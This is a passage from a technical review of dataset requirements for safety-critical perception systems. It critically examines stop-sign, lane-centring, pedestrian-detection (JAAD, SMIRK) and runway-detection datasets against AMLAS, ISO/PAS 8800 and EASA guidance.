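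If the benchmark is the source, a more basic problem is that its images are suited to training a classifier rather than a detector. Each image is a crop containing one sign with a narrow border, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which publishes the benchmark. A detector has to find signs in a whole street scene, and the crops contain almost none of the trees and advertising boards that it might mistake for signs.

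The benchmark also has far less variety than its size suggests. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images of each physical sign as the car drove past, so the 51,840 images show only 1,728 signs, an average of 40 signs per class. They kept all the images of a sign in the same subset. Hawkins says only that 20% of the images in each class went to internal testing. If a team picked those images at random, a sign would have about a 0.1% chance of having no images in the test set. Nearly every test image would show a sign the model had already seen in training, and the internal test score would be too high.

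### More combinations than images

DR5 requires samples of "each viable combination" of the features. Neither text states the number of combinations, but the feature list gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728. If each of the 43 classes needs every combination, one image of each would take 74,304 images. That is more than the whole dataset contains, even before the team sets any aside for testing.

This is an upper bound because some combinations are not viable, such as low sun dazzling a camera in the dark. Ruling out every combination of glare and darkness removes 432 of the 1,728 and leaves 55,728 across the 43 classes, still more than 52,000. The team could rule out others, but neither text lists the viable ones, so nobody can say whether DR5 was met. A requirement to cover every pair of feature values would be far easier to satisfy.

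The reported check appears to cover one feature at a time. Both texts show the levels of rain, fog and glare in a few sample images and report a shortage of heavy rain. A dataset could have plenty of heavy rain and plenty of half-hidden signs but no half-hidden signs in heavy rain. If the images came from the benchmark, darkness should also have been scarce, since Stallkamp and colleagues recorded it in daytime.

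To fill the gaps, Hawkins's team uses generative AI for rain and glare and "simple mathematical models" for fog, then inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images. An inspector can tell whether synthetic rain looks plausible, but not whether it affects the detector as real rain does. Testing that requires some real recordings in heavy rain.

### The fog test

The verification data include extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog gets special attention because it is particularly challenging for the car's sensor. The detector is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

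The team uses DeepCert, a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed to measure how a classifier's accuracy falls as an image gets worse. For haze, it blends every pixel with a fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

The image is unchanged at ε = 0 and is a solid block of colour at ε = 1. Hawkins reports that the mAP of the chosen detector, "Model 3b", stays at 0.9 or above up to ε = 0.5.

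That value is not a visibility in metres and does not correspond to any of the four fog levels in MLR2. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, whereas the formula obscures the whole image equally. By the standard exponential law for light in fog, a sign 80 m away is half obscured when visibility is about 350 m, but visibility must fall to about 86 m to half obscure a sign 20 m away. A team would need to fix the distance before it could say what weather the test represents. It would also need to test human drivers on the same images, and neither text reports such a comparison.

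The graph may not show a stop-sign detector. Paterson and colleagues (2025) call it an "illustrative example". The 2021 DeepCert paper also has a model 3B, but that model classifies cropped images into seven German speed limits and is scored by accuracy, not mAP. Graphs of this kind can also mislead. In the DeepCert results, one speed limit seemed almost immune to haze because both of the larger models output that limit for a blank image.

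If the same fog formula also filled gaps in the training data, the test would measure performance in a kind of artificial fog the detector had already been trained on. The result is best read as a demonstration of how to find a limit. Hawkins sensibly suggests using such a limit to renegotiate the system's requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

### The shortfalls as failure-mode rows

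Neither text prints a failure-mode worksheet. The rows below reconstruct one from the problems above, with invented thresholds.

| Column | Coverage | Labelling | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Development data | Verification data | Verification data |
| Failure mode | No images of the "STOP CHILDREN" sign | Some half-hidden stop signs have no box | All images show German roads, where most signs stand on the right |
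| Cause | The team removed German signs but did not compare the rest with the UK list | DR3 does not require every sign to have a box | The team reused an existing archive |
| Effect | The detector ignores the sign and the car drives on while children cross | The test does not count misses of these signs, so the team releases a detector that fails SR1 | The test does not reveal misses of signs on the left, and the car enters a junction at speed |
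| Requirement | At least 300 different patrol signs, at 100 or more places (provisional) | At most 1% of stop signs within 80 m may lack a box | All recordings shall come from UK roads, through the production camera in its production position |
| Check | Count physical signs, not images | A second team labels a random sample without seeing the first labels | Compare location logs and mounting records |

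The coverage row exposes a gap in SR1, which does not specify whether "stop signs" include a sign in a patrol's hand. The safety engineers have to settle that before anyone collects images.

The 1% in the labelling row is derived from SR1 by the same worst-case calculation as the label tolerance for cyclists. If the measured miss rate is at most 4%, the true rate is at most 4.96%, just within the permitted 5%. No similar calculation supports the figure of 300 patrol signs.

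### A more detailed chain for lane centring

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the upper part of the chain in more detail. In its example, a car drives along a US highway at 31 m/s (about 70 mph) and uses a camera and a learned lane detector to stay in the centre of its lane.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
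| Vehicle | The probability of leaving the safe drivable area is below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The sideways position error does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Learned component | Four requirements limit position errors, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

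This improves on MLR1 in two ways. Recall and precision have separate limits, so a detector can't make up for missed markings with fewer false alarms. The perception requirement also limits consecutive errors. The study equates 94 frames with 0.94 seconds, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 m.

Shahbeigi and colleagues justify each link between the component and the model in writing, which makes the weak links easier to find. Their model of how errors persist from frame to frame leads to a required accuracy of 0.973. They then lower this to 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. They cite other safeguards in the system and offline test results but do not show the calculation. The position limit has a simpler flaw, which is that it is set as a mean squared error, so its value of 0.66 is in square metres. This corresponds to a typical error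 of 0.81 m, but the perception requirement allows only 0.66 m.

The chain stops at the model, and Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the dataset meets rigorous requirements of its own, leaving the derivation of those requirements to future work. They prepare for that work by tying each performance requirement to defined parts of the ODD, such as sun or rain. Together, these parts must cover every condition relevant to the model. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to degraded camera images.

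Setting a recall threshold for a specific condition makes it much easier to derive a data requirement. If recall on lane markings must exceed 0.910 in rain, the verification data need enough lane markings in rain to measure it. MLR2 is unclear about whether the stop-sign detector must reach 0.90 in each condition or only across all conditions combined, so a team could interpret it as allowing them to pool rainy and dry images.

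## An audit and a built system: pedestrian detection

Both derivations stop before anyone compares the requirements with images an outsider can inspect. Two older projects on pedestrian detection went further. In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public video dataset against their requirements for a car at a UK crossing. Two years later, a Swedish team adapted those requirements, generated data to meet them, and built an emergency-braking system in a driving simulator.

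Both teams worked before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. They trained small detectors that newer ones have long outperformed, so their miss rates are mainly of historical interest. Their reasoning from requirement to data remains more useful, and they published enough numbers for a reader to check it.

### Where the 50 m and 50 cm come from

The requirements run from RQ1 to RQ17. The first three concern the detector. The other 14 concern the data and are grouped under the four AMLAS criteria.

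RQ1 requires the detector to identify pedestrians from 50 m away, about twice the distance the car needs to brake from 60 km/h at the assumed rate. Braking takes three seconds, and a car that held 60 km/h for that long would cover exactly 50 m, so the team may have multiplied speed by time without allowing for the car slowing down. The extra distance gives the detector another second and a half, or 45 frames.

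The 50 cm limit on position errors has less support. Gauerhof and colleagues offer only their judgement that an error of this size leaves a sufficient safety margin. The limit also conflicts with their assumption that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to cross. If someone stands 80 cm from the crossing and the detector places them 50 cm too far away, the car will drive on. Widening the one-metre zone to 1.5 m would allow for the error.

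RQ14, which requires each labelled box to enclose the whole pedestrian, also follows from the 50 cm limit. RQ15 adds that a box may be at most 10% larger than necessary in either dimension. An extra 10% in width is only a few centimetres. But a system that judged distance from the height of a box 10% too tall would place someone 50 m away about 4.5 m too close. RQ15 is therefore adequate only if the car measures distance another way, which the stereo camera in the example could do.

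### Fourteen requirements against one dataset

The dataset was JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), which researchers at York University in Toronto collected to study how drivers and pedestrians respond to each other. It consists of 346 short clips from about 240 hours of driving in North America and Europe. Gauerhof and colleagues reached these verdicts:

| Data requirement | Verdict | Reason |
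|---|---|---|
| RQ4–5: road images from a vehicle, with crossings of UK types | Failed | No UK locations; no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to change the lights |
| RQ6: pedestrians of the types that use UK crossings | Failed | No disabled people, too little ethnic variety, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| RQ7: image format like that of the car's camera | Passed | Compatible resolution |
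| RQ8: camera position like the car's | Passed | Below the mirror instead of above it |
| RQ9: sufficient range of environments | Failed | No fog; no variation in the sun's position |
| RQ10: sufficient range of pedestrians | Partly met | Varied ages, heights and walking speeds, but nobody runs |
| RQ11: sufficient range of distances | Failed | Most pedestrians are very close to the car |
| RQ12: sufficient range of occlusion | Partly met | Gates and cars hide some people; more examples may be needed |
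| RQ13: effects of system failures | Failed | No images with, for example, a scratched lens |
| RQ14–16: boxes of the right size, every pedestrian labelled | Could not be judged | No record of how anyone checked the labels |
| RQ17: comparable numbers for each class and feature | Could not be judged | Too little information about the numbers |

The joint verdict on RQ4 and RQ5 hides a pass, since JAAD's images do show roads from a vehicle. Only the crossing types fail.

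RQ9 to RQ13 each require a "sufficient" range without setting a threshold. A dataset can fail such a requirement when a condition is missing altogether, as fog is here, but no number of foggy images would clearly satisfy it. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest a better approach for RQ10. They propose comparing the detector's performance on individuals and on groups, which have up to 11 people in JAAD, then collecting more data on groups if it does worse on them.

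Their description of JAAD also greatly overstates its size. They report that 25 videos show designated, signalised crossings and that each yields about 82,000 images. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* page gives 82,032 as the total for all 346 clips, an average of 237 frames, or about eight seconds, per clip. A clip of 82,000 frames would last 45 minutes. The 25 relevant clips probably contain about 6,000 images rather than the two million their figure implies. Even 6,000 overstates the variety, because consecutive frames look nearly the same.

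Some of the reported absences are doubtful too. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) mentions people with umbrellas and hooded jackets in heavy rain or snow, and a few clips from sunrise and sunset in which the sun shines straight into the camera. A correction would probably not change the verdicts on RQ6 and RQ9, because fog and disabled people would still be missing, but it would change the countermeasure. A team that believed its dataset had no umbrellas might spend its budget on collecting images of them before examining the ones it already had.

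### Two verdicts that deserve another look

Gauerhof and colleagues judged that JAAD met RQ7 based on resolution alone, although they had justified the requirement by differences between lenses, such as distortion. Under RQ3, they object that the clips came from consumer cameras. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) lists three camera models, with fields of view of 100, 110 and 170 degrees. A 170-degree lens strongly distorts people near the edge of the image, so a check on RQ7 should compare the lenses as well.

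Accounts differ on which camera filmed most of the JAAD clips. Rasouli and colleagues attribute 276 clips to a Garmin that records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, while the 2016 paper attributes 293 to a Highscreen that records 1,280 by 720. A team that relied on JAAD would have to inspect the files to resolve this.

RQ14 to RQ16 remained undecided because the records of label checking were missing, but the published description reveals one problem. Rasouli and colleagues say that annotators used a separate "people" label for groups in which they could hardly distinguish individuals. A box around a group can't be within 10% of the smallest box around one pedestrian, so these boxes violate RQ15 even when drawn as intended. A team could exclude them from training and scoring if it recorded the decision.

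The team could have a sample of the remaining boxes re-annotated, as Penquitt and colleagues did with KITTI. The team would also need to name the release it used, because the 2017 paper gives 337,000 boxes and York's page now gives 378,643.

### What the miss rates can and cannot support

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a small neural network on JAAD. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, was 29.03% for all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The table below breaks this down by height and gives separate figures for pedestrians in snow.

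| Height in pixels | Unobstructed | Unobstructed, snow | Over 75% hidden | Over 75% hidden, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 39.30% | 62.18% | 55.89% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 13.78% | 36.49% | 27.65% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 9.08% | 25.72% | 32.21% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 4.44% | 19.05% | 12.39% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | not given | 31.03% | 34.00% |

None of the published miss rates covers the distance that RQ1 is about. The highest for unobstructed pedestrians, 46.78%, is for people who appear small, but JAAD's wide-angle cameras make people look small even at short range. If the Garmin's 110 degrees is its horizontal field of view and its lens causes no distortion, a person 1.7 m tall appears about 23 pixels tall at 50 m and 50 pixels tall at about 23 m. At 23 m, a car travelling at 60 km/h can no longer stop comfortably.

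The average distances reported by Rasouli and colleagues strengthen the verdict on RQ11. They are 6 to 20 m for pedestrians who cross or may cross, and 20 to 45 m for bystanders. A team that scored a detector only on the people nearest the road could get an excellent result without testing it on any pedestrian at 50 m.

RQ1.1, which allows no more than one miss in five frames, also remained untested, because Gauerhof and colleagues had no pipeline that could evaluate it. A miss rate is no substitute for that test. If misses were independent, a rate of 7.96% would produce two or more misses in about 5% of five-frame sequences, and a rate of 46.78% would do so in about 77%. But misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hides a person in one frame usually hides them in the next, so the true proportions could be quite different.

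The snow results show that a detector does not necessarily perform badly on a thin slice of the data. Most JAAD clips show no snow, yet the detector missed fewer small pedestrians in snow than overall. The reason may be contrast, since dark clothes would stand out against white ground. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2018), in *It's Not All About Size*, labelled the clothing of JAAD's pedestrians and found that nearly 70% wore dark clothes on both the upper and lower body.

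But these results do not show that the detector is safe in snow. The images show snow on the ground but, as Gauerhof and colleagues point out, no falling snow. They also don't report how many pedestrians each cell contains or how they divided the clips between training and testing, so the differences could be due to chance or to a few easy clips.

### SMIRK: the same requirements in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues avoided JAAD's problems by generating their own images. SMIRK is an emergency-braking demonstrator for country roads that runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, developed it with industry partners and published the code, data and safety case.

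When a radar detects an object ahead and a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small object detector, to check whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses the part of the image that contains the object and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. If the reconstruction is good and the detection passes a few plausibility rules, SMIRK brakes at full force.

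The team held a hazard workshop and identified two hazards:

| Hazard | Severity | Can the driver control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to brake | Very high | Yes, by braking |
| Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian | High, possibly fatal | Hardly at all |

Gauerhof and colleagues had left needless stops, or ghost braking, out of their analysis. A team that includes them needs test images of things that are not pedestrians. Needless stops are also the reason for the safety cage, which is meant to reject false alarms but can reject real pedestrians too.

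Most of SMIRK's requirements are adapted from RQ1 to RQ17. The 50 cm limit remains, and the distance for most performance requirements rises to 80 m. This fits the new speed limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in four seconds. Borg and colleagues took the required detection rate of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Their tests showed that SMIRK could achieve this rate, but not whether the rate is safe enough.

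### From "sufficient" to "complete"

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements and linked them to 12 model requirements in a traceability matrix. Each mark in the matrix means that a data requirement helps to satisfy a model requirement. The 50 cm limit, for instance, has marks for all three labelling requirements, so an engineer who wanted to relax the rule about box sizes could see which safety limit the change would affect.

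The matrix has columns for only 19 of the 20 data requirements. It omits the requirement for both positive and negative examples, which should be linked to ghost braking. It also classes the limit on consecutive misses as "not related to the data requirements". But measuring consecutive misses requires unbroken image sequences, so there should be a requirement that the verification data include them.

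The team deliberately removed the word "sufficient" from the requirements it adapted, so RQ9's "sufficient range of environmental factors" became the "complete range". Completeness is much easier to check, but only because the ODD is minimal. SMIRK drives on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Because the ODD has only one kind of weather, data from that weather covers the complete range. If the team added rain, fog and dusk at several intensities, it would face the same combinatorial explosion as the stop-sign detector.

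Even in this small world, not every requirement is clearly met:

- The data must include pedestrians from "standing still" up to 15 km/h, but the scripts use speeds of only 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s.
- The data must show the effects of system failures, but the scripts vary only the figure or object and its movement. They include no failing sensor.
- The data must include partly hidden pedestrians. An empty road has nothing to hide behind, so the only partial views are of people entering or leaving the image.

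Borg and colleagues support the first of these requirements with a plot of bounding-box shapes. The plot shows that pedestrians' arms and legs take many positions, which is evidence that the data include walking and running. A count of pedestrians by speed would have revealed that the data include nobody standing still.

### Eight figures and 4,928 scenarios

The simulator's catalogue has eight suitable human figures, including one child and one construction worker. For each figure, the team scripted 616 scenarios. In 560 of them, the figure crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car. In the other 56, it moves along the road towards the car or away from it. This gives 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road.

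The team gave each dataset different figures so that the detector could not pass a test by recognising someone from training.

| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

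This split is stricter than assigning images at random, but it creates a coverage defect. The requirements call for "all types of pedestrians" in the ODD, but the development data contain no child or construction worker. The team could not easily have fixed this, because the catalogue has only one figure of each type. Training on the child figure would have left no unfamiliar child for verification.

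The balance check did not reveal the defect because Borg and colleagues ran it on the three datasets together. They compared the proportions of children, men and women with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's human figures, close to their 12% share of pedestrians killed, but they make up none of the development data and a third of the verification data. A balance requirement for each dataset would have exposed the difference.

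Labelling was much simpler than with JAAD because the simulator identifies which pixels belong to each figure, but even perfect labels produced some odd scores. In one image, a pixel or so of the pedestrian below a visible arm made the ground-truth box far larger than the visible part of the pedestrian. The detector drew a sensible box around the visible part, and the test counted it as a false positive.

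### Results by slice

Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the verification. The table gives the share of pedestrian images in which the detector missed the pedestrian, calculated from the published counts.

| Verification slice | Pedestrian images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
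| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Man (the construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The coverage defect, a lack of children in the development data, did little harm within the 80 m range that the requirements cover. SMIRK found the child in 99.4% of images within 80 m, and it missed fewer than 1% within 50 m, even with the safety cage. The child accounts for 4,126 of the detector's 4,255 misses, but almost all of these occurred beyond 80 m.

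Beyond 80 m, SMIRK missed the child in 4,035 images and the two adults in about ten. Borg and colleagues attribute the distant misses to the small number of pixels a child occupies. This is plausible, but the misses could also occur because the child is an unfamiliar figure. The team could separate the two explanations by comparing the child with an adult of the same height in pixels.

The reassuring result within 80 m applies to one child figure on an empty road. Its 67,534 images come from 616 scripted scenarios, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent images would, and confidence bounds for slices have to account for this. Real children are harder to detect, and in their 2018 study of JAAD, Rasouli and colleagues found that two of the best detectors of the time had trouble with children and with people carrying umbrellas or wearing hoods.

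### The construction worker

The safety cage has a more serious problem, which the discussion of the results does not mention. On the verification data, the cage rejected 2,762 pedestrian images that the detector had classified correctly. Of these, 2,546 showed the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. All the pedestrians were within 50 m of the car.

The published tables do not list the number of construction-worker images within 50 m. The three pedestrian figures followed the same scripts, so the number should be close to 29,000, a third of the total. The cage would then have rejected about 9% of them. The requirement allows a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m. SMIRK's average miss rate is about 3%, which meets the requirement, but its miss rate for the construction worker is almost certainly above 7%.

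The likely cause is a gap in the development data. The cage learned what people look like from three figures in office or casual clothes, and a construction worker probably looks different enough for the cage to treat as an anomaly. SMIRK's policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes such errors worse, because a pedestrian whom the cage rejects once stays rejected in later images.

The strict split exposed the problem. On the internal test data, whose figures also wear office or casual clothes, the cage rejected only 21 pedestrian images. If the team had mixed all eight figures across the datasets, the construction worker would have been in the cage's training data and the defect would probably have remained hidden. The cage could then have rejected pedestrians on the road who wore a new type of clothing.

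The cage also affects another verdict. These are the main results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

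No configuration of SMIRK that the team had met all four requirements as originally written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement. One requirement originally allowed two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the limit in the results section is 3%. SMIRK fails the 1% limit with the cage and the limit on false positives without it. A safety case should include this result or justify the change from 1% to 3%.

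### What happened when SMIRK braked

The team also tested the whole system. They combined starting positions, pedestrian figures, angles and speeds into 2,430 possible scenarios, then chose 25 that together include every pair of values. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25. It never braked in 13 further scenarios with geometric shapes. It also passed a second round of tests with small random changes to the numerical values.

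Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and SMIRK slowed the car to 3 m/s before impact. SMIRK recognised both pedestrians immediately, so no improvement to the dataset would have prevented these collisions.

The system tests did not reveal the problem with the construction worker. The worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios and four of the altered scenarios. If SMIRK failed in one approach out of 11, it would still pass eight independent tests almost half the time.

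There is little evidence that SMIRK avoids ghost braking. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the data contain few objects a detector could mistake for a pedestrian. SMIRK's success with cubes and pyramids does not show that it would ignore a tree trunk or a road sign.

### Both cases as failure-mode rows

Neither team published a failure-mode worksheet for its data. The rows below reconstruct one from their requirements and results.

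| Dataset and failure mode | Possible effect | Data requirement | Evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD: hardly any pedestrians 50 m away | The car detects people too late for a comfortable stop | RQ11 | Failed; average distances are 45 m or less | A required number, and a miss rate at 50 m |
| JAAD: no crossings of types found only in the UK | The detector misses people at an unfamiliar crossing | RQ5 | Failed; no UK recordings | A test at UK crossings |
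| JAAD: unchecked labels, and single boxes around groups | The model learns to overlook people | RQ14–16 | No verdict | Re-annotation of a sample |
| SMIRK development data: no child | The car does not brake for a child | All pedestrian types in the ODD | 99.4% of child images detected within 80 m | More than one child figure |
| SMIRK development data: no construction worker | The cage rejects a real pedestrian and the car does not brake | All pedestrian types in the ODD | About 9% of images rejected within 50 m | A limit for each figure, and a retraining experiment |
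| SMIRK, all datasets: nobody stands still | The detector misses a stationary person | Speeds from standing still to 15 km/h | SMIRK braked in three system tests | Images of standing people in the verification data |

The JAAD rows give good evidence of the defect but little of its effect. Gauerhof and colleagues could establish that UK crossings were missing without training a model, and their finding would also hold for a much better detector. But they had no UK images, so they could not measure how much the gap mattered. An audit like theirs takes little enough work that a team can do it before committing to a dataset, which is probably its best use. As they expected, JAAD was not sufficient for their car, though they still consider public datasets useful for exploring and refining requirements.

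The effects of missing pedestrian types can be measured in SMIRK because the team controlled everything from the figures' clothes to the brakes. One missing type did almost no harm within 80 m, while another caused thousands of rejections. But everything was done in a simulator, and the same project wrote the requirements, generated the data and judged the results. A team in that position can relax a limit without noticing. Borg and colleagues published enough for outsiders to audit SMIRK as Gauerhof and colleagues audited JAAD.

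### Later work

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) points out that SMIRK's data do not sufficiently represent inner-city crossings, because each scene has only one pedestrian. SMIRK's ODD allows no more than one, so this was not a defect for SMIRK, but it would become one if the system were used at such crossings. The extended dataset, MoreSMIRK, has up to three people crossing from each side. Four arrangements from either side alone give eight patterns. Combining the arrangements from both sides, with six different time offsets, adds 4 × 4 × 6 = 96, for a total of 104.

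Gu and colleagues' software tracks pedestrians in real video and looks for the most similar of these patterns. They tested it on PIE, a dataset with more than 150 annotated crossing videos. The method could help with a requirement such as RQ10, since a team could count how many of the 104 patterns its dataset contains instead of debating whether the range is "sufficient". The count would not show whether a detector can handle the groups.

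Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on dataset safety gives a more recent example that follows ISO/PAS 8800. The dataset has 10,000 images for a driver-assistance system that assigns a class to every pixel. Reviewers trace that number back to the system's requirements and check that it is statistically adequate for the ODD. Where they find gaps, the team adds simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data. Adding the scenes only makes a test possible, and the system's score on them is the evidence, although Abbaspour and colleagues say the addition provides objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements.

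*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tries out a method for engineering requirements on a simulated braking system much like SMIRK, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller. It lists pedestrian size, clothing, lighting and weather as variations that could make the system violate its safety requirements. SMIRK's ODD fixed lighting and weather, and SMIRK's results suggest that clothing alone can cause a violation.

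## Aviation case studies: runway detection for landing

A runway is easier to specify than a pedestrian because it stays in one place, its markings follow a standard pattern, and aircraft approach it within a narrow range of angles. Aviation engineers can therefore write much of the ODD as numbers and check each image against them.

In vision-based landing, a camera films the runway and software works out where the aircraft is relative to it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage system. A learned detector draws a box around the runway, the next stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional geometry converts the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation.

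Aircraft can already land automatically, but current systems are expensive and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle, so crews use them only in bad weather (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023, *LARD*). But most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen while landing in good weather, often because a pilot misperceived something. A camera system could help in these landings, and later in airliners with a single pilot.

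If the detector misses the runway, the aircraft loses one source of guidance. The crew or autopilot can usually rely on another source or climb away and try again, though a miss late in the approach leaves less time. Detecting the runway in the wrong place is more dangerous because the software may not detect the error. The aircraft could then descend too early, drift off the centreline or line up with a parallel runway.

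Small errors matter at long range. In a 1,024-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60° field of view, a 45 m wide runway 6 km away is about 7 pixels across. If the software estimated distance from that width alone, a one-pixel error would change the estimate by 800 to 1,100 m.

### The European objectives and their status

EASA sets out what it expects of learned components in a concept paper, currently at Issue 02. Under objective DA-03, applicants define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to the whole system's operating conditions. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's or, exceptionally, wider if the extra data improve the model.

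The objectives in the table build on those parameters. The wording for DM-08 and LM-16 follows the summary in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. EASA's "test data" are called verification data in AMLAS.

| Objective | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Writes data quality requirements for relevance, origin, traceability, annotation, format, accuracy, resolution, protection from corruption, completeness, representativeness and independence between datasets |
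| DM-08 | Confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
| LM-16 | Demonstrates coverage of the ODD parameters, for which EASA anticipates checking pairs of parameter values |

EASA does not set numerical thresholds for representativeness. To assess completeness, it suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the samples in every combination. Six parameters with five intervals each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but only 375 if the team checks parameters in pairs (15 pairs with 25 combinations each).

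These objectives are guidance, and their successors were still drafts in early December 2026, when EASA still called the new version "Proposed Issue 3". Issue 02 dates from March 2024 and the proposal from 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A team working to Issue 02 should check the numbering and wording of its objectives again when the final version appears.

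EASA is also preparing regulation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second notice was due in 2026.

The accompanying industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are developing it jointly. It will describe how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, the joint committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of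 31 December.

### From an approach to parameters and ranges

Cappi and colleagues based their method on their own reading of the ED-324 draft. They applied it to LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset that Ducoffe and colleagues had built mostly from Google Earth Studio images. The method starts with an "approach cone", the set of positions and orientations an aircraft may have while landing. Distances are measured from the aiming point, 300 m beyond the start of the runway.

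| ODD element | Range or restriction | How LARD samples it | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away (150 m to 5.6 km); descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°; up to 4° to either side | Distances as in a full approach; random noise around the middle of each angle's range | Aeronautical standards for the ranges; none for the noise |
| Orientation | Yaw and roll up to 10° either way; nose 0° to 8° down | Random noise around the middle of each range | As above |
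| Runways | Striped "piano" marking; aircraft in the cone of one runway only; nothing hides the runway | 32 runways at 16 airports for training; 79 at 40 airports in the synthetic test images | Marking standards; a simpler task for the detector |
| Weather and light | Clear daylight | Several times of day | Limits of Google Earth Studio |

The ranges have better support than the distributions. Ducoffe and colleagues added the noise to imitate the variety of real landings, but they did not fit it to recorded landings. Cappi and colleagues suggest using real traffic observations to define typical trajectories. Those observations could also supply a target distribution for each angle.

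In the last row, the image generator determined the ODD, although an ODD should determine which images a team collects. Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the system to clear daylight. They passed the restriction up to the system level, as the process requires. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and light, so the restriction is no longer necessary.

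The team next translates the system's ODD into image properties. For geometry, it projects the runway's corners into the image from every permitted position. Weather is harder to translate, but mist, for example, might be expressed as a range of contrast and brightness values. The distribution of those values should depend on the airport, because Toulouse and Montreal have different weather.

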